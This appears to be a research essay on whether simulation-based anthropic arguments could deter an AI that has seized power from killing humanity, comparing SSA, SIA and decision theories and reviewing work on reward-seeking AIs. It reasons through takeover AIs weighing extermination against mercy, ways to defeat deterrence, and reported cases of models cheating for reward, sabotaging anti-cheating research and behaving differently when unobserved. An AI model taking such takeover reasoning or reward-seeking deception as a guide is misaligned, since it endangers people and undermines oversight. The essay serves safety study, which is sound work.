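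When asked what to do if a decision depends on such a belief, dadadarren gave an answer he called "simple yet unsatisfying". If the agent is simply self-interested, "there is no rational choice to be made". If it wants the best result for a group whose members all decide the same way, the rational choice depends on the proportions in the group, not on who "I" am. A comment on *The first person perspective is not a random sample* suggests that people drift towards the group's interest because no strategy can serve their own.

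A selfish Dr. Evil would therefore have no reason either to surrender or to fight on. A selfish takeover AI would likewise have no reason either to spare humans or to kill them. On Adlam's view, the same AI could rationally believe either that it is simulated or that it is not, and act on that belief. On either view, humans could not rely on the AI's reasoning to protect them, and would have to hope that its habits or training inclined it towards mercy.

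### One world or two

These views affect the running example less than one might expect. Pure self-locating uncertainty requires a single world to contain several beings that the AI might be. In this example, an AI that wonders whether it is simulated is only wondering which world is actual, and the answer depends on what has happened in history.

Elga's principle doesn't apply to it either. He limits indifference to observers in the same possible world. He calls the unrestricted version absurd because it would require you to take seriously every imaginable world that contains a brain in a vat with your experiences.

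Adlam mostly sets aside cases that mix the two kinds of uncertainty, but she suggests that there may be a right way to divide one's credence among worlds, after which one is free to divide each world's share among its observers. She also thinks that purely self-locating information should not change one's opinion about which world is actual. In Sleeping Beauty this makes her a "double halfer", who stays at 1/2 for heads even after learning that it is Monday. The AI's credence that it is simulated should then stay at 0.001, however many simulations the success world contains. The perspective-based view seems to give the same result, since anyone can assess the claim "humans aligned their AI" from a god's-eye view. So a selfish AI does get an answer in this case, and on causal decision theory it is not to spare anyone. Weatherson could still object that nobody knows the chance of human success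 well enough to call it 0.001.

The doubts about self-location matter much more if success and failure both happen somewhere in the same universe. In that case, self-sampling with the narrow class and self-indication both gave 0.50, but Adlam would let the AI choose any other credence. If the AI thinks it equally likely that one civilisation in 500 succeeds or that none does, she would let it choose any credence from 0 to 0.5 that it is simulated, but no higher, because half of its credence belongs to a universe in which nobody runs simulations.

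## From credence to choice: four combinations and the evidence about real AIs

A takeover AI needs a decision theory as well as a credence before it can act. An AI that follows SSA with the narrow class is 0.1 per cent confident that it is simulated. If it is a causal decision theorist, it counts only the ten planets that its own mercy might win, and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten planets isn't worth the near-certain loss of one. If it is an evidential decision theorist, it also treats its choice as evidence about what the other simulated AIs do. They reason exactly as it does, so if it spares its humans, all thousand simulated AIs in the success world do the same. Together they win 10,000 planets, and a 0.1 per cent chance of that is worth the near-certain loss of one.

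Suppose the AI has a non-indexical goal, such as more paperclips anywhere, so that it values a planet equally whichever AI wins it. Two rules for credence and two decision theories then give four combinations:

| Credence | Decision theory | Weighted gain from sparing | Spares? | Smallest reward per AI that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | Causal | pR = 0.01 | No | 999 planets |
| SSA | Evidential | p × NR = 10 | Yes | about 1 planet |
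| SIA | Causal | pN × R = 10 | Yes | about 1 planet |
| SIA | Evidential | pN × NR = 10,000 | Yes | about 0.001 planets |

The AI weighs each gain against a loss of (1 − p)c = 0.999. (SIA also divides both the gain and the loss by 1.999, so that the credences add up to one, but this can't change which of them is larger.)

SIA doesn't determine the choice by itself either. An AI that follows SIA spares its humans here under either decision theory, but only because there are a thousand simulations. With fifty, the gain would be 0.5 under causal decision theory and 25 under evidential decision theory, so only an AI that uses evidential decision theory would spare them.

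### Counting the copies once

The updateless AI got its answer of 10 by adding up what its policy would achieve in each world. The number of simulations, N, entered that sum once, because a thousand AIs would each collect a reward. The AIs in the two middle rows of the table also multiply by N once, but at different stages. The evidential AI that follows SSA multiplies what is at stake in the success world and doesn't change that world's probability. The causal AI that follows SIA multiplies the probability and counts only its own reward.

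Armstrong notes that these two kinds of agent generally make the same decisions, so no one can tell from an agent's choices alone which rule or decision theory it uses. If a takeover AI spared people, they would not know whether it thought its chance of being simulated was 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent.

An evidential AI that follows SIA multiplies by N twice, first by treating its own existence as evidence for the world with a thousand AIs, and then by taking credit for what all thousand win. Armstrong observes that the result depends on how much responsibility an agent takes for a joint decision. If this AI credited itself with only a thousandth of the 10,000 planets, its weighted gain would fall back to 10.

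The match between the middle rows also depends on what the AI values. Here are the gains again for three kinds of AI, each to compare with the same loss of 0.999:

| | Total over all copies | Average over copies | Its own planets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, causal | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| SSA, evidential | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SIA, causal | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| SIA, evidential | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

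For an AI that cares about the average, the middle rows still match the updateless answer, which is to show no mercy. The evidential AI that follows SIA counts the copies twice, and this now changes its decision. It calculates a gain of 10 from showing mercy, so it spares its humans.

An AI that wants planets only for itself doesn't care what its copies win, so it makes the same choice under both decision theories. That choice then depends only on its rule for credence. Under SSA it behaves like the updateless AI that is selfish in the psychological sense, and under SIA like the one that is selfish in the physical sense.

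The evidential figures assume that all thousand simulated AIs decide alike. Real ones would differ in small ways, and an AI might expect only k of them, counting itself, to choose as it does. Its gain under SSA is then 0.01k, so k must be at least a hundred to deter it. Under SIA the gain is 10k, which is enough even if k is one. Humans who want to deter an AI that follows SSA therefore need it to believe it has a lot in common with its copies.

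### Is it a mistake to count twice?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it is, using an example in which the number of observers is the same whatever happens. Anthony DiGiovanni discusses the example in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (EDT is evidential decision theory). Suppose you are 50 per cent confident of a mathematical statement, and you check it with a calculator that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the calculator displays "true", Christiano thinks it is obvious that you should now bet as someone who is 99 per cent confident would.

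Suppose, though, that a hundred copies of you each have a calculator, and all of you care about your total winnings. Every copy that sees "true" can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If it is true, about 99 copies see "true" and win $99 between them. If it is false, about one copy sees "true" and loses $1,000. Before anyone looks at a calculator, the expected result of accepting is

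½ × 99 − ½ × 1,000 = about −$450,

so you would all want each other to refuse. But an evidential theorist who sees "true" and updates to 99 per cent will calculate

0.99 × 99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = about +$88,

and accept. She has used the calculator's reliability twice, once to revise her opinion of the statement and once to count the copies who see what she sees. Christiano concludes that an evidential theorist should put her prior probabilities into the calculation and let the count of copies do the work of updating.

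A takeover AI that counts twice would likewise accept terms that are very bad by the prior probabilities. Suppose the simulators offer each AI a hundredth of a planet instead of ten. The policy of sparing then has an expected gain of 0.01 planets and an expected loss of 0.999, yet the evidential AI that follows SIA still calculates a weighted gain of 10, so it would give up Earth. The humans of the success world would benefit, since they would owe a thousand AIs ten planets in all rather than 10,000.

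The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that double counting can also lead to a certain loss. The example is the pair of bets that came up in connection with Armstrong's theory, with the amounts tilted slightly in Beauty's favour. Any Beauty will take the one on Sunday, which wins or loses about $15. The one at each awakening costs about $20 on heads and pays about $5 on tails, and what she makes of it, leaving out the small change, depends on how she counts:

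| | Expected value of the bet at each awakening |
|---|---|
| SSA, causal | ½ × (−20) + ½ × 5 = −$7.50 |
| SSA, evidential | ½ × (−20) + ½ × 2 × 5 = −$5 |
| SIA, causal | ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 5 = about −$3.33 |
| SIA, evidential | ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 2 × 5 = $0 |

The small change makes the last figure slightly positive, so the Beauty who counts twice accepts and loses about $5 however the coin lands. She bets as if the probability of heads were 1/5, which is lower than either the halfer's or the thirder's credence. DiGiovanni notes that Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have constructed a similar trap for evidential theorists who follow SSA with a wide reference class, so the problem isn't unique to SIA. In the running example, an AI that puts all observers in its reference class and thinks both worlds have equally many has a credence of about 0.5 and will also count its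 copies twice.

### The defence of updating

DiGiovanni accepts this arithmetic but denies that it reveals an error. He argues that Beauty would commit on Sunday to avoiding the Dutch book if she could, and that if she can't, the second bet is a good one. He adds that evidential decision theory only ranks available actions. If Beauty has committed herself on Sunday, she can't take the second bet on Monday, so she isn't acting against her beliefs by declining it.

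One might object that a belief has little point if you would commit in advance never to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that Beauty does act on it whenever she has a decision left to make. He compares his position to the philosopher Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality", the view that what you ought to do now depends on your present state of mind, not on your earlier plans.

He admits he has no argument against someone who simply thinks choices should be best from the standpoint of the prior. But he thinks the Dutch book was supposed to show people who didn't already hold that view that they would suffer for updating.

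He also argues directly for updating. How strongly my evidence supports a world depends on how likely I was to exist in that world and, if I did, how likely I was to be one of the observers there who see what I see. If I was certain to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the result is SSA with a wide reference class. If my chance of existing grows with the number of observers, the result is SIA. Neither result relies on bets or decision theories. He thinks an agent unsure whether to accept causal or evidential decision theory would find it very odd to have to settle that before deciding how probable heads was.

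His most effective argument may be that evidential theorists who refuse to update can fall into the same trap. He credits Conitzer with a 2017 case in which Beauty's awakenings differ slightly in ways that are irrelevant to her decision. The coloured papers from the section on self-sampling illustrate this. With the narrowest reference class, a Beauty who sees red lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. She also expects to make the same decision on a day when she sees blue, because the colour doesn't affect the bet. She therefore counts two awakenings after tails, gets the same figures as the Beauty who follows SIA, and loses the same $5.

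A real takeover AI would be in this position, because its sensors would pick up noise that no other AI had seen. If its reference class contains only AIs that share its exact evidence, including the noise, its credence that it is simulated rises to about one half. If it still expects all thousand simulated AIs to decide as it does, its weighted gain is about 10,000. So the figure of 10 in the second row of the first table holds only for an AI that ignores such details or includes AIs with different noise in its reference class.

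DiGiovanni also describes the opposite failure, in which copies share all their evidence but might not choose alike. In his version of Carlsmith's red-jacket case, one of ten people gets a red jacket after heads, and all ten do after tails. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays $1 + C on heads and costs $1 on tails. The group loses on average unless C is at least 9. But someone who keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads, and who thinks the others may decide differently or doesn't care about their money, will accept for a smaller C, which undercounts the ten people who would lose money after tails. A rule against updating therefore gives the best overall result only if everyone with the same evidence makes the same choice and cares equally about everyone's winnings.

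In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai raised a different worry. An agent that expects to update later will often want to rewrite itself first so that it won't, so most of the thinking in the universe would come from agents that had stopped updating long before. Dai thought it would be strange if the correct way to reason were one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because earlier versions of them arranged it, and nobody has done that for him. He agrees that an agent should often make itself updateless, but thinks it should use its beliefs at that moment as its new starting point.

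The timing would then matter a great deal for a takeover AI. If it followed SIA and rewrote itself after the takeover, it would keep 50 per cent as its starting probability for the success world and permanently overvalue the simulators' offers. If it became updateless before considering its own existence, it would start from 0.1 per cent and count its copies once.

The Dutch book looks weak against a takeover AI, because the AI had no equivalent of Sunday, when the first bet is made. The calculator case is harder to dismiss. If the copies face a thousand such statements, half of them true, they can expect to win about $49,500 and lose about $500,000, and these losses occur in the actual world rather than a merely possible one. An evidential theorist can avoid them by treating her decisions about all the statements as linked, because she will then see that a policy of accepting loses far more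 than it wins, whatever her own calculator displays.

A takeover AI can avoid the dispute in the same way if success and failure both happen. In the universe of a million civilisations, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and takes responsibility for all its copies, knows that a policy of sparing humans gains 10,000,000 planets and loses 999,000. It doesn't need to know which of the AIs it is, so there is no risk of double counting. The dispute matters only when the AI is unsure which world is actual. Even then, it doesn't affect whether a paperclip maximiser spares its humans on the terms of the running example, only the smallest offer that would persuade it to.

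### What training would reward

It is hard to say which of the four combinations a real AI would use. Decision theorists usually sort people by their answer to Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is in the closed one, while evidential theorists take only the closed box because people who do that nearly always get the million.

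Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors put problems of this type to language models from several companies in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some questions had an answer that every decision theorist accepts, and others asked for the model's opinion on matters that decision theorists dispute. Opinions varied a good deal between models, but the models that did better on the first kind of question tended to lean towards evidential decision theory. Those models are now long out of date. Their answers were also opinions about stories, and a model that recommends taking one box may not take one box itself when it has something to gain. We also can't infer from a preference for one box whether a model would follow SSA or SIA.

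The way models are trained gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite leaning. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mentions in a footnote that this process should in theory select for causal decision theorists. Its example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he can tell that you will pay him when you get there. If you are a causal decision theorist, you won't pay, because paying gains you nothing once you are in town. The driver can foresee this, so he leaves you in the desert.

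The footnote is about whether an AI's separate actions would cooperate to seize control of its reward when the last action could keep all the benefit for itself. It adds that the theory may not hold in practice, because repaying the other actions would take so little that even slight regard for them would be enough.

In the running example, suppose such training covers a million histories, of which 1,000 contain a thousand simulated takeover AIs each and 999,000 contain one real takeover AI each. If every AI that spares its humans receives a score equal to the number of planets it wins or loses, the scores from the success histories add up to 1,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 10,000,000, and those from the failure histories to −999,000. Training would therefore favour mercy by about ten to one, the same ratio as for a causal AI that follows SIA. The ratios match because each copy is scored separately,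 which gives histories with more copies more influence on training.

Each AI's score could instead be the total for all the copies in its history. If the copies try out mercy independently, the planets won by the others are mostly noise, and training still teaches each AI to value its own ten planets. But if the copies share a random seed, they all try the same thing at once, and every simulated AI that shows mercy scores 10,000. The success histories then contribute ten billion, and training teaches the AI to count its copies twice. One commenter on the calculator example pointed out that training could go wrong in this way. If the developers scored each AI on its own planets and averaged the scores within each history before adjusting the model, the success histories would contribute only 10,000, and the AI would learn to act like a causal theorist who follows SSA.

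Nobody could run this training, since it would require real takeovers. But the thought experiment suggests that an AI's implicit rule for assigning credence might depend on small engineering choices its developers made for other reasons, and that the AI might never have considered SSA or SIA as theories.

Redwood Research describes another habit that training might instil. Some AIs might act as though they were in training, however strong the evidence that they weren't. This could make an AI's credence almost irrelevant, because the AI would ignore base reality when choosing what to do. An AI with this habit would do better in training than one that relaxed whenever it wrongly thought training was over. The pressure towards the habit may be weak, though, if during training the AI is never as confident that it has been released as it becomes once it really has been. An AI with the habit would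 be easy to deter, provided that it expected whoever was scoring it to value mercy.

### Whose reward does it want?

The first table assumed a non-indexical goal, but training may produce a different one. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seeker" for an AI that mainly wants to do well in training and evaluation. Such an AI might want a high score on its current episode (the stretch of activity that shares one reward). *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (March 2026) judges that AIs that want on-episode reward are the most likely kind of reward-seeker in the near future. It rates AIs that want reward beyond the episode, and that protect this goal from being trained away, as moderately likely.

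An AI that wants reward only for its own episode belongs in the last column of the second table. It doesn't benefit when its copies win, so whether it can be deterred depends on whether it uses SSA or SIA, not on its decision theory. Matolcsi's simulators also reward the AI only after it has given up its chance to take Earth, so their offer would deter this AI only if it believed the reward would come within the same episode.

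Alexander Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disputes some of the reasons for expecting indexical goals. Developers increasingly train a model to delegate parts of a task to copies of itself, or to keep working after a summary has replaced its earlier memory. To succeed, the model must treat other instances as on the same side, which could teach it a goal that they all share. He also mentions an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat for reward sabotaged research on preventing such cheating. He takes this as mild evidence that it wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily, and so cared about more than its own score. If he is right, the first column of the table is the more realistic one, and the choice of decision theory matters again.

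In a February 2026 post, "Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?", Alex Mallen of Redwood Research asked whether such AIs could be influenced from afar. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* summarised his argument in May. He argues that many of these AIs want little, so whoever ends up in power could easily reward the ones whose behaviour they approved of, either by rewarding the earlier actions retroactively or by anthropic capture. An AI that expected this might change its behaviour without ever hearing from whoever would reward it. Mallen calls this possibility plausible but quite uncertain.

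Mallen mostly worries that this would work against us. An AI that expected a rival of its developers to end up in power might help that rival, hoping for a reward. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a related speculation by Carlsmith, in which a short-sighted AI helps with a takeover because it thinks it may be in a simulation run by an AI that has already taken over. These AIs would be responding to the same kind of incentive as in the hope for mercy, but someone else would decide which behavior to reward.

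The remedies he suggests would therefore affect both. Developers might train AIs to respond only to their developers' incentives, or monitor an AI's written reasoning and step in when it starts to think about rewards from anyone else. An AI successfully trained this way would be harder for a hostile successor to recruit. It might also ignore kindly simulators in a luckier world, unless it regarded them as its developers.

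### Testing what models do with such beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model acts for the sake of reward by changing its beliefs about reward and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Researchers could adapt this method to simulations, for example by teaching one copy of a model that simulators reward mercy and another that they reward conquest, then giving both a chance to seize control of something. If the copies behaved alike, it would be hard to argue that beliefs about simulators were guiding them.

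Even a difference would need careful interpretation. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. Such a model could act mercifully in a test because it had inferred what the researchers hoped to see, and might not do so once it had nothing to fear from them.

Habdank proposes testing whether a belief in simulators would make AIs more honest, but his case so far depends on an analogy with people. He cites research in which people with psychopathic traits behaved antisocially much less often if they believed in inescapable divine monitoring and punishment. He sees a similar pattern in AI models that behave well under observation and deceive when they think nobody is watching. The analogy is loose. People who hold such beliefs may differ from those who don't in many other ways, and they have usually grown up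 in communities that reinforce those beliefs. The belief also has to be firm, whereas a takeover AI that reasons its way to a credence of 10 per cent, or even 50, still thinks it may well be unobserved.

A takeover AI would be far more capable than any model researchers can test today, and could think about what it wanted for as long as it liked before deciding what to do with Earth. Redwood Research expects the goals of fitness-seekers to be unstable under that kind of reflection. "Reward" is a clear enough idea while someone else provides it, but an AI that has taken over controls the process that computes its reward, and may have to work out again what it is trying to achieve.

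## Whether deterrence survives without the probability

In the running example, every extra simulation comes with another ten planets, so it is hard to tell whether the AI is responding to the number of simulations or to the total payment. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Nate Soares, Oliver Habryka (who runs the forum where Matolcsi published his scheme) and Lucius Bushnaq (an AI safety researcher) argued that only the payment matters.

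### A fixed budget

Suppose the humans of the success world set aside B planets and divide them equally among the simulated AIs that spare their humans. The updateless calculation then gives a policy of sparing an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)c, neither of which depends on the number of simulations. With p = 0.001 and c = 1, the AI spares its humans only if B is more than 999.

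If the budget is only 100 planets, the humans can't compensate by running a billion simulations. An AI that follows SIA would then be 99.9999 per cent sure that it was simulated, but each simulated AI would get only a ten-millionth of a planet. The expected gain is 0.1 planets, against an expected loss of 0.999, so the AI doesn't spare anyone.

| Total budget (planets) | Simulations | Credence in being simulated (SIA) | Reward per AI (planets) | Expected payment, pB | Spares? |
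|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 100 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | No |

The AI in the top row spares its humans although it is 99.9 per cent sure that its world is real. The AI in the bottom row kills everyone although it is almost certain that it is in a simulation. A causal decision theorist who follows SIA makes the same choices as the updateless AI in all four rows, because extra simulations make it more confident that it is simulated but reduce its reward enough to cancel the effect.

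In Soares's more extreme version, humans survive in only a billionth of all possible histories but run a trillion simulations there, so the odds of being simulated are a thousand to one. If sparing humans meant giving up the whole universe, the AI should refuse, because even if the survivors gave it everything they owned, that would be worth only a billionth of a universe to it in expectation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet. Soares conceded that this could make the deal worthwhile, but still held that the simulations and their number contributed nothing.

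### Who pays for the reward

In 2022, Soares criticised a cruder plan, in which people ask a takeover AI for half of the reachable universe. They promise to use their half to run a huge number of copies of the AI and to reward the copies that cooperate. If the reward comes to 1 per cent of the universe, agreeing leaves the AI with 0.51 universes (the half it kept plus the reward) instead of the whole universe. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible therefore refuses, however many copies the people promise to make.

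The AI cannot work out the probability that it is a copy and then use it to decide, because that probability depends on what it decides. If AIs of this kind agree, nearly all of them will be copies. If they refuse, nobody will ever have the resources to make the copies, and the only AI will be the real one.

Matolcsi agrees that this plan would fail. In his scheme, the AI's reward comes from worlds where humans solved alignment without its help, so it isn't being rewarded with its own planets. He accepts that this is acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't interact, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Despite his post's title, he sees this as luckier humans giving up resources to save unluckier ones, not as a trick.

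On average, the humans give up roughly what Earth is worth to the AI. At the minimum budget of 999 planets, they have a 0.001 chance of having to hand the planets over, so they give up about one planet on average and save one with a probability of 0.999. Someone who values a distant planet full of happy people as much as Earth gains nothing from this, and loses if the humans offer more. Matolcsi says it is a bad deal for such a strict utilitarian. He wants it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and he expects enough other people will feel the same way.

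Habryka is less sure that he would pay. Anyone rich enough to run the scheme could build a new Earth in their own universe instead, which he thinks would be much easier. If most successful humans agreed with him, the AI would have to count worlds where humans succeed but don't pay as failures too, which would lower p.

### Why run more than one simulation?

Matolcsi grants that for an updateless AI that maximises paperclips, a million rewards of ten planets are worth no more than one reward of ten million planets. He would still run a million simulations because the first AI to take over may not be updateless. He thinks it could easily be closer to a causal decision theorist, or might not maximise expected value at all. Such an AI might care a great deal about whether it was *probably* in a simulation. Since running the simulations takes few resources compared with the rewards, he would divide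 the same total reward among as many simulations as possible.

Whether it helps to divide the planets among many simulated AIs depends on how the AI departs from the updateless ideal. An AI might follow SIA but ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 per cent. If a single simulated AI would get all 10,000 planets, this AI dismisses the idea that it is simulated and kills its humans. If the planets are divided among a thousand simulated AIs, its credence that it is simulated is 0.50, and it spares the humans. Dividing the planets also works better on an AI that follows SIA but has no use for more than ten, because any more would be wasted on it.

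A causal decision theorist who follows SSA with the narrow reference class reacts in the opposite way. A single reward of 10,000 planets is enough to deter it. If the humans divide those planets among a thousand AIs, as Matolcsi prefers, each gets only the usual ten, which isn't enough to deter it. Humans who didn't know which kind of AI they were dealing with might do best to offer a few enormous rewards and many modest ones.

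Greenblatt would leave out the simulations where possible. He argues that if the AI doesn't use causal decision theory, the humans only have to predict accurately whether it would show mercy, and provide the paperclips if it would. This would also avoid the moral problems of creating minds that may be conscious. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could make such a prediction without running something very like a simulation, in which case the two proposals are effectively the same.

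Greenblatt himself raised a further difficulty for any trade based on prediction. The AI would have to give up the most during the takeover and just afterwards, when it might not yet be good at predicting what humans in other worlds would do. If those humans know that its choice didn't depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward it. He thinks a binding promise made in advance might be enough to solve this.

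### How small a share could be enough

Bushnaq compares the situation to a fight over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win, she and Bob may still agree to divide the pie without fighting, but Bob's share will be about as small as his chance of winning. Bushnaq sees no reason why simulating Alice should get Bob any more. In the running example, humans who offered everything they owned in the success world could persuade the AI to give up at most p/(1 − p) of its own universe, or about a thousandth. Bushnaq adds that people will survive only as long as humanity's share can sustain them, even if that is just a year.

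Greenblatt accepts the comparison but guesses that a hundred-millionth of the AI's resources would be enough to keep it from killing people. If the AI spares them, its main loss could come from delay. If it has to build its first factories somewhere other than Earth, it starts to spread through space later, and some galaxies move out of reach or fall to aliens. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce what the AI could reach by at most a hundred-millionth.

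Let c be that hundred-millionth. If humans had an even chance of success, they would need to set aside only slightly more than a hundred-millionth of their own universe. Matolcsi notes that if every living person received an equal share of the universe, eighty people's shares would cover this. With p = 0.001, humans would have to set aside 999 times as much, about a hundred-thousandth of everything, or the shares of some 80,000 people. Greenblatt's illustration, in which the AI gives up a hundred-millionth and gets back a millionth, works if p is above about 1 per cent. Soares thinks the relevant p may be so small that the survivors couldn't get even a single star in exchange.

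The budget would also have to be much larger if humans wanted to influence how the AI took over. Matolcsi expects an AI racing other AIs might use weapons of mass destruction if that improved its chance of winning, even if he reduced its reward for every death. The whole universe is at stake at that point, and any reward he proposes is worth far less. Habryka thinks sparing people would still be risky after the takeover, because they might build a rival AI.

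### Betting as if the world is real

Because of these losses, an AI could be nearly certain that it was simulated and still have good reason to act as if it weren't. Suppose the reachable universe contains 10^22 stars and the AI would lose a hundred-millionth of them, or 10^14, by delaying for a year. If it is 99.9999 per cent sure that it is simulated, sparing its humans has an expected loss of 10^8 stars and an expected gain of only ten planets. To deter it, the simulators would have to match the size of the reward to what it could lose in base reality.

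Matolcsi reasons this way about his own life. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (November 2024) argues that simulators would probably take a special interest in people who are thinking about simulations. So while he is writing about the subject, he thinks he is probably in a small simulation that contains little besides himself and will soon end. He sees a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky first. But if a friend offered him a $100 bet that it would appear, he would decline. The money would be useless to him if he were about to be switched off, but if his world is real, he could spend it on preventing human extinction, and the consequences could be enormous. He therefore makes nearly all his decisions, including bets, as if he lived in base reality.

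The same essay describes an AI that gets this wrong. Humans in a dispute with aliens ask an oracle, an AI built only to make honest predictions, whether their president will in ten years approve of having gone to war. The oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation that takes little computing power, run by beings who want to influence oracles in real universes and who are more likely to favour the aliens. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and the humans give up their border planets. Matolcsi mostly blames the humans' question, because they asked for a probability when they should have given more weight to the case where their decision mattered most.

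He makes an exception for simulators who live in a vast universe and hand out rewards there, since decisions inside their simulations could matter more than decisions in a small base reality. Two months earlier, in the post about sparing humanity, he had suggested that most of what we can hope to achieve might depend on such rewards. He also suggested using this possibility against a takeover AI. Some of the simulations could have a normal Earth in a much smaller cosmos, which might lead a real AI to suspect that its own world sat inside a far larger one, and that even a small share of the larger one would be worth more than everything it could see. Greenblatt doubts that this would work as described, because securing mercy in a universe that counts for more should also take more resources.

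Some AIs don't value anything that happens inside a simulation. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips, and conclude that nothing it does matters if it is simulated. Rewards inside the simulation can't deter this AI, but Matolcsi's rewards can, because his are real planets. Nelson's AI doesn't have this problem, since a calculation done inside a simulation is still a calculation. In his 2007 blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson mentions a harder case, an AI whose goals explicitly refer to things outside any simulation. Real planets might satisfy some AIs of this kind, but not one that cared only about what it achieved as the original AI in base reality, because as the original, it can never collect them.

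One might also doubt whether the AI should ask where it is. A commenter on *Our Reality* (2025), an essay about who might be simulating us, argued, much as an updateless theorist would, that only the probabilities of whole worlds matter to a decision, however many copies of an agent each world contains. He added that he treats the physical world as his reality because he thinks it is what he should care about. Another commenter replied that someone who cares about his own survival should also care about simulators who might switch him off. An AI could agree with the first commenter about copies and with the second about what to care about. The simulators' rewards would then matter to it regardless of how many simulations they ran.

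### Rival simulators

An AI that has seized power could also run simulations. Bushnaq imagines one that has wiped out humanity and wants to make sure its younger self would not have been deterred. It simulates young AIs that have just taken over, and lets them pursue their goals undisturbed. If the humans of the success world run s simulations, the AI needs to run about sp/h to reduce its younger self's credence that it is in a human-run simulation to h. With p = 0.001 and a thousand human-run simulations, a hundred AI-run simulations would reduce this credence to about 1 per cent. The AI needs so few because it is far more likely than the humans to be in a position to run any.

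Elga worried about a "brain race" of this kind between Dr. Evil and his opponents, and Nelson's list of things that could go wrong includes an AI that makes many simulated copies of itself. But extra simulations in which an AI has nothing to win or lose change neither the expected gain nor the expected loss from mercy, so they have no effect on an AI that weighs up outcomes. Bushnaq himself doubts that there would be an arms race, since a sensible paperclip maximiser would choose whatever led to the most paperclips.

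Matolcsi replies that the expensive part for the AI would be outbidding the humans. Take AIs that follow SIA and want planets for themselves. To cancel an expected reward of 10 planets for mercy, the victorious AI would have to give about nine planets to simulated AIs that had killed their humans. It would then be spending nine planets to keep one. It could afford to compete only if the humans had offered less than twice the minimum, or 1,998 planets in all. (An AI that only wants paperclips to exist somewhere could pay its copies at no cost, because they would make the same paperclips with the planets as it would. But for the same reason, the payments wouldn't influence them.)

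Others might want to reward different behaviour. Soares asked why simulators should reward an AI for being kind to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or making corkscrews. He expects most of the competition to come from AIs in other failed worlds, which might offer to make two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples. With all such offers included, the AI should spare its humans if pB is greater than (1 − p)c plus whatever it can expect to receive for killing them.

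Matolcsi thinks humans would usually win such an auction for Earth. To a staple maximiser, Earth is just another planet, and it would be foolish to give up ten planets for it, but some humans would gladly do so. The AI could also accept several offers at once by leaving Earth alone and making whatever the other bidders wanted everywhere else. One commenter wondered about simulators descended from other intelligent animals, such as crows, who might reward an AI or a human for treating crows well. Matolcsi answered that no crow had lived through a war with primates and promised to reward primates who showed mercy, whereas some of the humans running his simulations would remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families.

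*Our Reality* argues that we are probably in a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser with no interest in rewarding anyone. It simulates species like ours to see what kind of AI they build, which helps it predict what other superintelligences it may meet as it spreads through space and decide how much of its resources to put into defence. *Our Reality* predicts that such a simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to an AI, so a takeover AI inside it would gain nothing by killing people or by sparing them.

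If these simulations were very common, an AI that followed SIA would be almost sure that it was in one. But they would add nothing to the case for or against sparing its humans, so it would spare them on the same terms as before. They could still undermine Matolcsi's plan for dealing with AIs that reason less carefully. An AI that simply asked what its most likely simulators wanted would no longer identify those simulators as the humans of the success world, and might conclude that nobody cared what it did.

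### Offers and threats

An offer leaves the AI better off than if the other party had ignored it, while a threat is a promise to make the AI worse off in a way that also leaves whoever carries it out worse off. The distinction matters because many people who favour updateless reasoning expect a well-designed agent to ignore threats.

Suppose the humans of the success world promise no rewards and instead threaten to punish each simulated AI that kills its humans, with a punishment it would dislike as much as losing H planets. Punishing takes resources, so the humans will do it only if they expect the threat to work. If AIs of this kind give in, each real one loses a planet. If they are known never to give in, the humans have no reason to punish anyone and the AIs lose nothing, so the AIs' best policy is to refuse.

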